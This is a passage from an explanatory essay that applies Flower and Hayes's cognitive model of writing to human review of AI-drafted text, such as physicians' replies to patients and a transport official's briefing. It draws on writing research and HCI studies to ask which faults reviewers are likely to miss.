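# Reviewing text that AI has drafted: Flower and Hayes's writing process and human oversight

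## How Flower and Hayes describe writing

In delegated drafting, AI writes the full draft of a text and a person instructs it, reviews the result and approves it. One well-studied case is doctors' messages to patients. A patient writes through a hospital's online portal, a language model drafts a reply, and the physician reads the draft, edits it as needed and sends it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. The live trials ran mainly in the inbox of Epic, a medical records system, and clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City used only 19.4% of the drafts. Editing can even take longer than writing from scratch, according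 to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The arrangement still depends on the physician's review, and Timothy Burdick, a doctor on the Dartmouth research team, says in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that physician oversight will always be necessary. This makes the physician's review an oversight check, which is a human review that people rely on to stop an AI system's errors before they take effect. Whether people should rely on it depends on what reviewing involves and how much of it a person can do with a text she did not write.

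Writing researchers still largely use terms that Linda Flower and John R. Hayes of Carnegie Mellon University introduced around 1980. In *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981), Flower and Hayes ask what guides a writer's moment-to-moment choices. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, trace the assumptions of current research and teaching back to models of that period. Software designers also use the theory. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) uses Flower and Hayes's list of processes to decide what help an AI assistant should offer and when.

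### Listening to people write

Flower and Hayes distrusted writers' later accounts of how they wrote, because people tend to report what they think they should have done. So they asked people to say whatever went through their minds while they were writing, including false starts, without trying to explain any of it. Hayes and Flower (1980) describe a typical session in *Writing as Problem Solving*. The subject sits in a quiet office with pencil and paper. The experimenter starts a tape recorder and hands over an envelope containing a topic and an audience, such as abortion, pro and con, for *Catholic Weekly*. The writer talks and writes for about an hour. The transcript, called a protocol, includes every "um", and the researchers read it alongside the essay and notes.

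Hayes and Flower (1983), in *A Cognitive Model of the Writing Process in Adults*, list some of the signs that researchers use to identify what kind of thinking a writer is doing. A writer who is calling up ideas tends to jot down single words or fragments. A writer who is putting ideas in order indents or numbers them. A writer who is turning ideas into prose writes whole sentences and often stops to ask something like "How do I want to put this?"

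A protocol is good evidence that a kind of thinking occurs, and of what comes just before and after it. It is weaker evidence of how common that thinking is, because Flower and Hayes deliberately modelled individual writers rather than an average one, and the subjects of the 1983 project all came from their own university. A protocol also records only what the writer manages to say, so it misses anything too quick or too habitual to put into words.

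### The parts of the model

The 1981 model has three units. The task environment is everything outside the writer that affects the task: the assignment, the intended reader and any text written so far. Long-term memory holds what the writer knows about the topic and about audiences, along with stock plans such as the journalist's who, what, where, when and why. The third unit is the writing processes of planning, translating and reviewing, with a writing monitor that governs switching between them.

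Planning means forming an internal representation of what to say. The representation need not be in sentences; one key word may stand for a whole network of ideas. To plan, the writer generates ideas, organizes them and sets goals. In the 1983 version, generating is a chain in which each remembered item cues the next, and the chain breaks when it turns up something useless. The most persistent searches that Hayes and Flower saw went three items past the last useful one. Organizing means choosing among these items and arranging them into a plan.

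Goal setting matters most for a study of review. Along with content, a writer retrieves standards for judging it, such as "Better keep it simple." The writer stores these standards and applies them later, when editing. The standards used to review a text therefore come partly from planning it.

Translating means putting planned ideas into written language. Hayes and Flower illustrate it with an invented student who is writing about the painter Henri Rousseau. She consults her plan and sees that she must next explain how Rousseau got into painting. She retrieves two facts, that he showed some early promise and that he painted very little until he was forty, and decides to join them with a "but". She only then looks for words, and as she does so she changes "Rousseau displayed" to "Although Rousseau displayed".

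Reviewing means evaluating and revising, and writers can review plans as well as text. In the 1983 report, reviewing has several purposes: to correct lapses in the conventions of written language, to correct inaccuracies of meaning, and to judge how far the text accomplishes what the writer wanted. A stranger with good grammar can correct the lapses in convention, but checking the meaning requires someone who knows what the writer meant to say, and judging the text's success requires someone who knows what the writer was trying to do.

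The writing monitor determines when a writer moves from one process to another. In 1980 Hayes and Flower wrote it out as ten rules, each pairing a condition with an action. Four of the rules vary between people, and the paper gives four settings for them. In one, the writer polishes each sentence before thinking about the next. In another, the writer gets everything down as it comes and reviews it afterwards. In a third, the writer wants a perfect first draft, and so completes the plan and then reviews each new piece of prose as it appears. In the fourth and most methodical, the writer plans the entire essay, writes it all out and then reviews it. Two rules at the top of the list are the same for everyone. Newly produced language in short-term memory triggers editing, and new information there triggers generating.

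### Processes inside processes

Flower and Hayes summarize their 1981 theory in four claims. Writing consists of distinct thinking processes, which the writer organizes while composing. Any of these processes can occur inside any other. Goals direct the work, and the writer builds up a network of them while writing. Writers create these goals themselves, by working out sub-goals that serve a larger purpose and sometimes by changing that purpose based on what they have learned by writing.

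Flower and Hayes's claim about embedding was an objection to the stage models then common in the teaching of composition, which divide the work into prewriting, writing and rewriting. They argued that these stages describe how a text develops on paper rather than how the writer thinks. A writer may still be planning in the final paragraph, and may revise an idea before writing any sentences. In their account, revision can happen at any moment of composing.

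In the 1980 paper's protocols, editing could interrupt any other process at any time, often in mid-sentence. One writer is still generating ideas when he says that he has to make the uses of something more general and "acceptable". He breaks off to say that this is the wrong word, and substitutes "important seeming". Generating could interrupt anything except editing. According to the 1981 article, evaluating, revising and generating can also interrupt any other process.

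In the simple case, one writing process interrupts another. A writer who gets stuck on a sentence may also go through the whole writing process on a small scale to finish it, coming up with ideas, ordering them, wording them and judging the result. Linguists call this kind of nesting recursion. More often, the writer uses a single process as needed and then returns to the sentence.

Flower and Hayes's "first day of class" example shows how quickly a writer can switch between planning, translating and reviewing. An English teacher has to describe her job for the readers of *Seventeen*, a magazine for teenage girls. After planning at some length, she tries to write an opening sentence. She first plans to jot down a possibility about the first day of class, then translates that into a question asking the reader to imagine her first day in a college English class. She immediately reviews the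 sentence, calling it lousy and saying that it sounds like "theme talk", the stilted prose of school essays. She is still reviewing when she groans that she is getting closer. She then returns to planning and thinks she could play up the sex angle a little. She translates that into a sentence about walking into the class and thinking about boys, tasks and the professor, then reviews it and calls it banal and awful.

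In seven remarks, the teacher has produced two sentences and rejected both. Flower and Hayes still count the episode as progress. The failure of the first sentence showed her that she could develop her goals further, and playing up sex is a goal she did not have until she wrote that sentence. The second sentence did not meet her tacit standards for acceptable prose. This is a short excerpt from one person's session, chosen to make a point, so it cannot show how often writers work this way. But it does show that a writer can hold criteria that she would have had trouble listing in advance and could hardly have put into instructions for someone else.

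### The goal network

Flower and Hayes use goals to explain why writing doesn't become a series of interruptions, even though any process can interrupt any other, and how a writer knows when she has done enough of one thing. Some goals concern procedure, like the remark "Let's organize this mess" in one protocol. Others concern what to say and what effect to have on the reader. Goals form a hierarchy. For example, one writer in the 1980 paper wanted to write about the "worries" of a particular group, divided these into a political issue and a philosophical issue, and then listed three or four topics under each. The goal network is the full set of goals, which grows as the person writes.

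Flower and Hayes emphasize the middle of this hierarchy. Poor writers, they say, often work from very abstract goals, such as appealing to a broad range of intellects, or from very small ones, such as finishing the sentence or spelling a word correctly. Abstract goals give little guidance about what to write next, and small ones give no reason to choose one sentence over another. Middle-range goals connect the two. One of their examples is "Give a brief history of my job," which a writer can set about doing. In a reply to a patient, "be helpful" would be a top-level goal, "fix this comma" a bottom-level one, and "ask about chest pain before reassuring her" a middle-range one. Flower and Hayes offered this difference between good and poor writers as a prediction, not as a measured result.

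Goals also change during writing. Before attempting her opening sentence, the teacher spent some time exploring ideas about her readers. She concluded that these girls would not be inclined to listen to an English teacher, so she planned to open with a question or put them in the middle of a situation, then move on to her job in general. This plan was much more specific than the assignment, and she developed it through her own exploration. Galbraith and Baaijen go further and argue that much of a text's content also takes shape only during writing.

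The goals, sub-goals and sketches of arguments that guide writing do not appear in the final text, as *TreeWriter* (2026), a paper on an AI tool for long documents, points out. The paper concludes that software should preserve this material so that writers can go back to it. It is missing from the final text whether a person or an AI wrote it. A reviewer who has only the finished reply to a patient can see that it does not mention chest pain, but she cannot tell from the reply that it should have.

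In their account of how writers begin, Flower and Hayes warn that people solve only the problems they define for themselves. Writers given the same assignment each work on their own representation of it. If a writer's representation leaves something out, such as what the reader already believes, she is unlikely to deal with it, however skilled she is. The warning also applies to people who check a text. A physician who thinks the job is to make sure that a reply reads well is unlikely to check whether it is medically correct.

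### What Hayes later took out

Hayes went on revising the model for three decades. His later version has no writing monitor and no processes labelled planning or revision. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes (2012) explains that he removed the monitor because in the old diagram it looked like a master process controlling all the others. He and Flower had intended it only to set the order of the processes, so that the model could represent both writers who do all their planning first and writers who plan as they go.

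The later model has task schemas instead. A task schema is stored knowledge of how to go about a particular job, such as revising or summarizing: what to aim for, which features of the text to attend to, whether to make one pass or several. Schemas differ between people, and instruction can change them. For evidence Hayes turns to an experiment that he and David Wallace published in 1991. Earlier researchers had found that college freshmen who have to revise a text mostly fix local problems such as spelling and ignore its organization. Wallace and Hayes gave freshmen eight minutes of instruction in what experienced revisers do, and Hayes calls the improvement in their revisions dramatic. Eight minutes is too little time to acquire much new skill. More likely the students had taken "revise" to mean something smaller than their teachers meant by it, which is the 1981 warning about problem definition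 over again. (Hayes and Flower had by then studied revision closely in its own right, in work of 1986 and 1987 with several colleagues.)

Hayes dropped planning and revision for a different reason. He thinks each subprocess should do only part of the job of writing, and both of these involve all of it. Making a written plan takes ideas, judgement, wording and the physical act of writing, so it is itself a small piece of writing, with the writer as its audience. Revising typically starts when someone detects a problem in an existing text. That person must then plan a solution, find language for it and replace the old text with the new. Galbraith and Baaijen summarize the four basic processes that remain. A proposer supplies ideas, a translator turns them into strings of language, a transcriber gets these onto the page, and an evaluator monitors the output of all three.

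This is a smaller break with the 1981 model than it seems, because Flower and Hayes had already refused to treat revision as a separate stage. Hayes goes one step further and treats revising as writing. A person working from a ready-made draft may need little more than the evaluator to make small corrections. But Galbraith and Baaijen note that a major revision can call on all four processes, so a reviewer who finds something badly wrong has to write as well as evaluate.

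Hayes also added working memory and motivation, which the early model lacked. He calls the omission of working memory an obvious oversight. He included motivation because it affects whether people write, how long they keep at it and, presumably, how much of their own language they edit. He concedes that his diagram still doesn't explain how motivation influences evaluation. This gap matters when applying the model to a tired doctor with a full inbox.

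### Is writing too fast for planning?

The most serious challenge to the theory comes from keystroke records. Flower and Hayes describe writers as solving problems by setting a goal, looking for a way to reach it and checking the result. In the traditional serial view of text production, the writer pauses to plan the next stretch of text, types it, and pauses again. If that is right, the pause before a keystroke should be long enough for the writer to plan the next words.

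Roeser, Conijn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Typing in tandem*, using six sets of keystroke data from children and adults writing texts of several sentences. They compared two statistical models of the gaps between keystrokes. One draws all the gaps at a given location from a single distribution, as the serial view implies. The other mixes a distribution of short gaps, which reflect only finger movement, with one of longer gaps, in which typing has to wait for planning. The mixture model did better in every dataset. In *Flow in mind, flow in fingers*, Roeser and Torrance report that around half of the gaps at word and sentence boundaries last about 150 milliseconds, whereas people in experiments need roughly a second to begin typing a single noun in response to a prompt. The planning must therefore have happened while the writers were still typing the previous words.

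In *Text Production and Comprehension by Human and Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a workshop of psychologists and language-technology researchers, Dux Speltz (2025) concludes from such work that problem-solving accounts of how people plan text "appear untenable". She thinks it at least plausible that the logic of a finished text does not come mainly from a logical representation in the writer's mind.

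Writers who look back at their text may not be rereading it. Chukharev, Roeser and Torrance (2025), in *Lookback supports semi-parallel, just-in-time processing in second language written composition*, cite an eye-tracking study in which adults writing argumentative essays glanced back at their text before 45% of their sentences. Only 29% of those glances involved sustained reading, even though just three forward eye movements in a row counted as such. In the rest, the writers' eyes mostly jumped between words. Chukharev and colleagues suspect that writers glance back largely to remind themselves of what they were about to say. In their own experiment, 39 American students wrote essays in English and in Spanish, which they knew less well. Excluding pauses in which they corrected errors, the students looked back more often before and within words when writing in Spanish, as one would expect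 if struggling for vocabulary had made them forget what they were about to say.

These findings suggest that it is hard to infer mental processes from a log. *IRIS* (2026), a tool that shows writers the history of their own documents, labels a long pause before a burst of text as planning and a segment with more than three deletions as reviewing. Judging by the keystroke evidence, labels like these will miss any planning that happens during typing. They will also miss reviewing when someone reads a paragraph carefully, finds nothing wrong and changes nothing.

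But calling the 1981 theory "untenable" goes too far. The keystroke studies concern the planning of words and sentences. A gap of 150 milliseconds is too short to compose a sentence in, but the writer could have decided ten minutes earlier to open with a question. Protocols have the opposite bias, because they record deliberate thinking and miss what is automatic. The grammar of the teacher's two sentences may well have come to her without conscious planning, but she explicitly rejected them and explicitly set a new goal in between. The keystroke studies do weaken the picture of a writer who does one thing at a time and switches between tasks. They also weaken the case for the writing monitor, which Hayes had already dropped for other reasons.

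### What carries over to AI drafts

An inquiry into AI drafts needs the goal network, but not the writing monitor or the assumption that people work out each sentence deliberately. If the physician had written the reply herself, she would have started with a rough purpose. Somewhere in the second or third sentence, she would have realized that the patient had not said how long the cough had lasted, or that she should promise nothing before the blood test came back. These realizations would have given her middle-range goals, which would have guided the rest of the message and been her criteria for judging it.

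Someone reviewing a finished draft needs the same criteria as someone writing one, but has to get them another way, either by thinking the case through before reading or by forming them while reading. In Flower and Hayes's protocols, evaluation is also embedded in composing. Writers evaluate the text while it is still taking shape, and rejecting a sentence can change the plan for everything after it. When a complete draft arrives at once, the reviewer can start evaluating it only after every sentence has been written. Delegated drafting therefore follows the sequence of stages that Flower and Hayes rejected as a description of how people write.

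Flower and Hayes studied people composing their own texts, so their theory doesn't settle how well people review AI drafts. A competent reader might be able to rebuild the missing goals quickly, especially in a short message about a familiar complaint. But the theory does suggest which faults reviewers are likely to miss. They should catch most spelling and grammar errors, since they can judge these from the page. They are most likely to miss faults they could recognize only by knowing the text's goals, especially when they never considered those goals part of the job.

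## What changes in the writing process when AI produces the draft

Suppose an official in a city's transport department has to write a one-page briefing for the deputy mayor, who must decide whether to renew a contract for night buses. She has a ridership report, last year's budget and a letter from the bus company. An ordinary task like this can show where a writer's goals come from, and which of them she would still have if she asked AI to write the page.

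### The briefing by hand

She starts planning by reading the request and the three documents, which is mostly generating and goal setting. She learns that the decision is due on Friday and that ridership rose 12% during the trial, and she now leans towards renewal. She then does some organizing by jotting down three headings: ridership, cost and recommendation. At this point her plan would fit almost any briefing about a bus service.

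Then she writes, "Night bus use has risen by 12% since the trial began." She has been translating, but she switches to reviewing before the next sentence because the words "since the trial began" make her wonder when that was. It was January, according to the report. Fewer people go out in January, so part of the rise may be seasonal. She now knows that her best figure is weak, and she has a new middle-range goal, to compare the trial with the same months of the previous year.

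Something similar happens with cost. As she writes that each trip costs the city $6, she imagines the deputy mayor asking, "Compared with what?" The obvious alternative is taxi vouchers for night workers, but her file doesn't include their price. She emails a colleague, learns that the figure won't arrive before Friday, and decides to recommend a six-month extension and a proper comparison instead of renewal. This changes the purpose of the page, so she plans again and rewrites the opening. Finally she reads the whole page through, which is probably the only step an observer would call a review. By then she knows which number she trusts least, what she looked for and couldn't find, and why the page recommends an extension.

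### The same briefing from a prompt

With AI available, she might not read the documents first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports on 12 people who thought aloud while an AI system gave them first a plan and then a draft. Five looked at the task material before using the AI, while the other seven opened it only after the AI had produced its plan and draft.

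Suppose the official reads the documents first, so she again knows about Friday, the 12% figure, and her own leaning. She uploads the documents and asks for a one-page briefing that covers ridership and cost and recommends renewal. Writing this prompt takes planning and a little translating, but she learns little from it because she is mostly recording what she has already decided.

The model then writes the page. It may outline the text and check it along the way, but the writer herself does not plan, put ideas into words or review during this step, and she learns nothing from it.

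Now she reads the draft, which is reviewing. The sentence about the 12% rise matches the report. She may still wonder about January, but when she wrote the text herself she had to choose the words "since the trial began", and now she can accept them if she sees nothing wrong. She may also learn something, such as a condition in the bus company's letter that she had skimmed past. She shortens one sentence, which is revising, and asks for a friendlier tone towards the company, which is a small piece of planning. Then she approves the page. By the end she knows what it says and that it agrees with her file.

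### What is left to judge the draft against

Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025), in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, describe AI drafting as a shift from plan/write/review to plan/delegate/review. They argue that handing the composing to AI disrupts the writer's cognitive continuity. The paper synthesizes 28 earlier works and reports no experiment, so this claim is a hypothesis.

When the official wrote one briefing by hand, she reviewed her text often, usually for a second or two, and each time she could still change what came next. When she prompted a model for the other, she began reviewing only after it had produced the whole draft. The short reviews had led her to set two new goals, which were to include a comparison with last year and the price of the vouchers. Without those reviews, nothing prompted her to set these goals. She also had no reason to change her recommendation,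 because the missing price had changed her mind when she wrote by hand. Hayes and Flower counted such changes of goal among the five main features of the writing they recorded, although their 1980 model of writing incorporated only the other four.

This leaves her with the goals she put into the prompt. If her goal is "a one-page briefing that recommends renewal", many bad briefings would meet it. A physician who finds a drafted reply in her inbox may have even less to go on, because she never had to say what she wanted. Her goal may be only to "reply to this message", which any polite, fluent and relevant reply achieves. She can check the draft conscientiously against that goal and still miss the question about chest pain.

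### Writing as discovery

A writer loses more by delegating the draft if Galbraith and Baaijen are right about where a text's content comes from. The classical models assume that a writer retrieves ideas from memory and then puts them into words. Galbraith and Baaijen think that much of a person's knowledge of a topic is instead implicit in the strengths of the connections in a mental network, which reflect everything the person has learned. A topic activates the network, which settles on whatever content best fits both the topic and the connections.

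One sentence can express only part of that content. In Galbraith and Baaijen's account, the sentence then feeds back into the network and dampens the part it has expressed, so the next attempt draws on what remains, which may qualify or even contradict the first. They illustrate this with an invented student explaining why a balance beam tips. The student writes that a greater weight on one side tips it, adds "if the weight is placed at the same location", then sees that the position matters, and ends by asking whether the answer depends on both weight and distance. They call this the knowledge-constituting process and distinguish it from a knowledge-transforming process, in which the writer rearranges ideas that are already explicit, often as notes, to suit her purpose.

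One participant in their research was writing about whether our dependence on computers and the internet is a good development. She had listed good and bad effects but had no conclusion. She asked on the page whether we should ban all internet use, answered no, and wrote that moderation is what matters. She then recalled an alcohol industry slogan about drinking in moderation, applied the idea to health insurers and online games, and arrived at the advice to enjoy the internet "but in moderation". She made that phrase her title, deleted the paragraphs that had led to it and wrote a short new ending, so the finished essay doesn't show how she reached her conclusion.

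The best evidence for the account is a 2018 keystroke study by Baaijen and Galbraith. Some writers made an outline first, while others only summed up their view in a single sentence. The researchers then measured how much each writer reorganized the text and how spontaneously they produced sentences. Spontaneous writers paused briefly between sentences and revised heavily as they went. Writers who reorganized more reported larger gains in their understanding of the topic. Spontaneous writers did too, but only if they had started from a single sentence instead of an outline. Spontaneous writing was also associated with worse texts. Writing that teaches the writer something apparently doesn't always produce a good text, which makes it tempting to have AI write the draft.

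These are correlations, and the writers rated their own understanding. Galbraith and Baaijen acknowledge that ordinary problem solving, done sentence by sentence, might explain the results without their network. The practical implication depends only on the weaker claim that people work out some of their views by writing full sentences. If so, the official who asks for a page recommending renewal has delegated part of making up her mind. She then reviews the page with a less developed view than she would have formed by writing it.

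The theory also implies that writers sometimes lose very little by delegating. When a writer's sentences match what she already explicitly knows, Galbraith and Baaijen expect that writing them won't develop her understanding. A physician who has explained the same harmless test result hundreds of times will probably discover nothing by explaining it again.

### The case that little is lost

In *AI Writing Tools Can “Think”*, Helberg (2026) argues that the user still does the thinking. In Helberg's view, the quality of the output depends mainly on how well the user can represent the context, audience and genre in a prompt, and on how she revises that representation as her ideas develop. Users also evaluate the output and change the prompt accordingly, in a cycle of planning and reviewing with the machine doing the translating in between. The official could read her first AI draft, ask "Compared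 with what?" and look up the price of taxi vouchers. The draft would then have served the same purpose as her own sentence about cost. Helberg's chapter makes a good case that people can work like this, but it offers no data on how often they do.

Delegation might also leave more time for planning. In *TreeWriter*'s survey of six researchers who regularly write long documents, four described sketching a structure, drafting sections with AI and then refining the text themselves. One of the six usually writes a one-page draft and has AI expand it to ten pages, which the researcher estimates saves about a week. That is a good argument for delegation, but this researcher still writes the first page, and much of the discovery may happen while writing it.

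People have also long approved text that someone else wrote. Managers sign letters that their staff have drafted, and editors publish articles on subjects they have never written about. Yukita and colleagues cite research on a "hierarchical" mode of collaboration, in which one person has control and the group divides the labor. They also cite a finding that the most common strategy in human groups is for one member to do the writing.

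The precedent suggests that people can review well without drafting, but in those arrangements a person has gone through the process of writing the draft. If the official writes the briefing and her manager signs it, someone in the office knows about January and the vouchers and will probably mention them. If AI writes the draft, perhaps nobody in the office knows about them. The official can question the model about its draft and may get a useful answer, but she has to review that answer too.

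### What people do with text that AI supplies

Helberg's cycle works best when people read AI text with questions of their own. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how people read AI text as they write. Nineteen people wrote an opinion on social media's effect on society, using an assistant that suggested text whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers had set the assistant, which ran on a GPT-3-based model, to favor one side. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking.

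The participants began much as Flower and Hayes would predict, by recalling their own experiences. When the suggestions appeared, one participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People generally accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict what they planned to say. One had meant to write more about the positives of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". That is a weak goal for a writer, since a great many sentences would meet it.

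Bhat and colleagues also analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI. Seeing suggestions about a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers accepted directly. The suggestions therefore seem to have influenced what people wrote in their own words. Yet the people interviewed felt in control because they could always edit the text later.

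The assistant was deliberately slanted, used an old model and offered text piece by piece, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a full draft from a current model. A full draft also doesn't interrupt the writer mid-thought. But it presents the AI's whole selection of topics before she has written anything, and there is no obvious reason she would be harder to steer.

Some people look for criteria before they judge a draft. Of the 12 people who thought aloud, four read the AI's plan first and used it to orient their evaluation, while five focused mainly on the draft. A plan supplies middle-range goals, but here the AI set them. Checking the draft against those goals shows whether the AI followed its plan, but not whether the plan suited the task.

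Writers who plan also seem to ask AI for less text at once. *Exploring EFL Secondary Students' AI-generated Text Editing While Composition Writing* (2025) sorted learners of English by whether they planned before drafting, and by whether they started from a whole AI-written article or built the text from smaller pieces. The largest group planned and worked in pieces, and the smallest planned and started from a whole article. Students who like to plan may prefer to work in pieces, so this doesn't show that whole drafts discourage planning.

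People may also remember little of a text that AI wrote for them. Yukita and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosmyna and others in which students wrote essays using only ChatGPT. The students had trouble quoting from their essays, and a few weeks later many couldn't recall which topic they had chosen. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) criticizes the experiment for selectively emphasizing findings that fit its hypotheses, and recommends giving participants enough time to write. More time might also change the memory result, since students in a hurry have more reason to paste ChatGPT's text. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people also misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. A reviewer who mistakes the AI's point for her own has less reason to check it.

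### AI that supports planning

Other tools present questions or help to arrange ideas, but leave the writer to write the sentences. She still reviews the text as she composes it, so success with these tools doesn't show that delegating the draft to AI is harmless. Results with these tools do show whether people plan more when AI helps them plan.

The clearest test is an experiment in *Moving Beyond Review* (Neshaei, Davis and Käser, 2026) with Pensée, a tool based on Flower and Hayes's theory. In three sessions, 93 trainee medical assistants in Switzerland wrote reflections on incidents at work. They had no help with planning in the first and last sessions. In the second, 45 of them planned by talking to an AI agent, which asked questions such as why things had gone well and what they would do differently, and listed their key points beside the page. The other 48 typed answers to the same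 questions in plain text boxes. All then wrote the reflection themselves, with AI feedback on its structure.

Average depth, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.29 to 0.45 with the AI agent and from 0.28 to 0.47 with the plain boxes. Structure scores, out of 6, rose from 2.13 to 4.38 with the agent and from 2.10 to 4.71 with the boxes. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure. In the last session, depth fell back to 0.30 with the agent and 0.33 with the boxes, neither significantly above the starting point. The paper's abstract attributes deeper reflections to support during planning and translating, which is easy to misread as a result in favor of AI, but students with the plain boxes did just as well.

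Even the shared gain needs some caution. In the first session students were asked about something that had gone wrong, and in the second about a success. The researchers also based both the questions and the depth scale on the same earlier scheme, so to some extent students earned points for writing about what the tool had just asked them. This is still encouraging for a reviewer, because it suggests that asking a specific question beforehand can give someone a specific goal.

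Pensée gives less reason to hope that people will put the effort they save into planning. Only three of the 45 students asked the agent a follow-up question, and each asked one, to clarify a term. The students' answers averaged 24.5 words in the first three messages and 8.5 in the last three. Neshaei and colleagues conclude that most students used the agent much like a worksheet.

In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) had 401 people write about gratitude, some with an AI that asked reflective questions and others with one that suggested words to continue the draft. The questions better preserved people's sense that the text was their own, although some people overlooked them. People rated the suggestions as more usable, but those who accepted more of them felt less ownership and control. However, a sense of ownership is weak evidence of good judgement, since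 Bhat's participants felt in control while the assistant was steering them.

Setting up an AI tool can be a form of planning. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 people spent a week with AI "partners" that they configured themselves, for instance to step in when a claim lacked evidence. Configuring the partners required participants to anticipate where they would have trouble. They often ignored the partners to avoid interrupting their writing, but when they responded, they used the suggestions to find ideas and to monitor their own writing. This is the best support here for the optimistic case, although the participants were still composing their own text.

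Students, at least, seem rarely to have AI write a whole draft. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students reported using AI to draft a proposal essay in 59 of 129 responses. Of these, 39 involved improving the writing, nine research or ideas, six generating part of the essay and two generating all of it. Students have reasons to underreport this, but research on their writing is probably more informative about AI as a helper than about officials or physicians who receive a finished draft.

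A writer who brings her own questions to an AI draft can re-prompt to rebuild many of the goals she would have formed by composing. But the studies suggest that people often read to see whether they agree with the draft. None of the studies asked some people to write a document and others to delegate it, then compared the goals each group could state, which would be the most direct measurement. The table shows what happens to each sub-process when a person delegates the whole draft. "Lost" means that she no longer does the sub-process and can't recover its results just by reading the page.

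| Sub-process | What happens to it | In the night-bus briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | Partly moved to the prompt, mostly done by the machine | She supplies the documents and the model selects the facts |
| Organizing | Done by the machine, unless she prompts with an outline | The model orders the page |
| Setting the main goal | Moved to the prompt | "Recommend renewal" |
| Forming middle-range goals while composing | Lost, unless her own questions bring them back | Comparing with last year; pricing taxi vouchers |
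| Translating | Done by the machine, except for the prompt | The model words the 12% claim |
| Evaluating sentences as they form | Lost to her, even if the model checks its own text | Wondering when the trial began |
| Evaluating the finished text | Kept | Reading the page against the file |
| Revising the text | Kept, or moved to a further prompt | Shortening a sentence; asking for a friendlier tone |
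| Changing the main goal because of the text | Mostly lost, but re-prompting can restore it | Recommending an extension instead of renewal |

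## How a reviewer finds faults in a text

To find a fault in a drafted reply, a physician needs an idea of what the text says and a standard that it fails to meet. Someone who believes that "accomodate" is the correct spelling can read the word ten times and see nothing wrong. Likewise, a reader who doesn't know the right dose can miss a wrong one.

### Comparing a text with a standard

In 1983 Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who studied how children write, divided revising into three steps: compare, diagnose and operate. The writer compares the text with what she meant to say. If the two differ, she works out what is wrong, then chooses a remedy and carries it out. According to Becker's *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, Bereiter and Scardamalia thought most writers read the version in their heads instead of the words on the page.

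A writer who finds a mismatch can also keep the text and change her intention. The official leaning towards a six-month extension might read a persuasive page that recommends renewal and decide that renewal is fine after all. She may be right, but if she changes her mind only because the page reads well, she has started judging her intention by the draft.

Noticing that something is wrong is easier than saying what it is. Scardamalia and Bereiter had 90 children in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades stop after every sentence they wrote. Each time, the children chose one of eleven evaluations of the sentence, explained their choice and then picked one of six ways to fix the sentence. They mostly chose appropriate evaluations, but only the eighth-graders, on average, could give appropriate reasons for them.

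Hayes, Flower and colleagues pointed out in 1987 that a reviser can judge a text by general criteria for good writing as well as by the writer's intention, which she has to infer if someone else wrote the text. The faults she notices also depend on why she is reading. Hayes notes that people who read a text as source material typically try to extract the gist and pay little attention to spelling, grammar or ambiguity, which an editor has to catch. A physician with forty messages to answer may well read a drafted reply only for its gist.

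### Detection, diagnosis and what to do next

Flower, Hayes and three colleagues described the steps of revision in a 1986 paper, "Detection, Diagnosis, and the Strategies of Revision". The reviser starts by defining the task, which may be as narrow as fixing the commas. She then reads the text to evaluate it. This is harder than reading to understand, because she also has to judge the text and imagine how its audience will respond.

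When something in the text fails to meet the reviewer's criteria, she forms a representation of the problem. This may be only a feeling that a paragraph sounds off, in which case she has detected the problem but not diagnosed it. She diagnoses it when she recognizes it as a familiar kind of problem, such as reassuring the patient before asking about her symptoms.

Next she chooses a strategy. She can ignore the problem, put it off or look for more information. If she decides to act, she can rewrite the passage or revise it. To rewrite, she abandons the existing wording and expresses the idea from scratch, which she can do without knowing exactly what was wrong. To revise, she keeps most of the text and repairs the fault, so she has to know what the fault is and how to fix it. Becker says novices tend to prefer rewriting because it looks easier, and to underestimate how much composing new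 text will tax their working memory.

The paper also reports a test in which students, teachers and professional writers had to turn a coach's letter to a colleague about college sports into a handout for freshmen. The researchers had planted problems in the letter. According to Becker, the expert writers detected only 58% of these problems, yet 91% were gone from their finished versions.

Even if the experts fixed every problem they detected, about a third of the planted problems must have disappeared without anyone noticing them. Flower and colleagues explain this with two rules. Under the precedence rule, a writer who discovers a problem with the whole text prioritizes it and stops looking for smaller ones. Under the density rule, a writer who finds many problems decides it is more efficient to rewrite everything. In both cases, the writer discards the old sentences along with their faults.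 Students had more trouble detecting the planted problems and added many new ones as they rewrote.

The gap between 58% and 91% is probably somewhat inflated. Participants thought aloud as they revised, so a writer who silently noticed a problem would seem to have missed it. A letter to a colleague also needs a lot of rewriting before it suits freshmen. The result still matters for anyone reviewing a nearly finished draft, because an expert who rewrites can remove faults she never noticed, while a reviewer who changes only a few phrases leaves every undetected fault in place. A fluent AI draft rarely has enough visible problems to trigger the density rule, so the reviewer has little reason to rewrite it.

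The reviewer could ask the model for a new version with almost no effort. "Make this clearer" requests a rewrite without a diagnosis, and it may well remove a muddle she hadn't identified. But the experts who rewrote this way were composing for readers they had in mind, about a subject they had thought through. If a model took a wrong dose from an old note, its second version will probably contain the same dose, and the reviewer will have a new text to check.

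### Five kinds of fault in one draft

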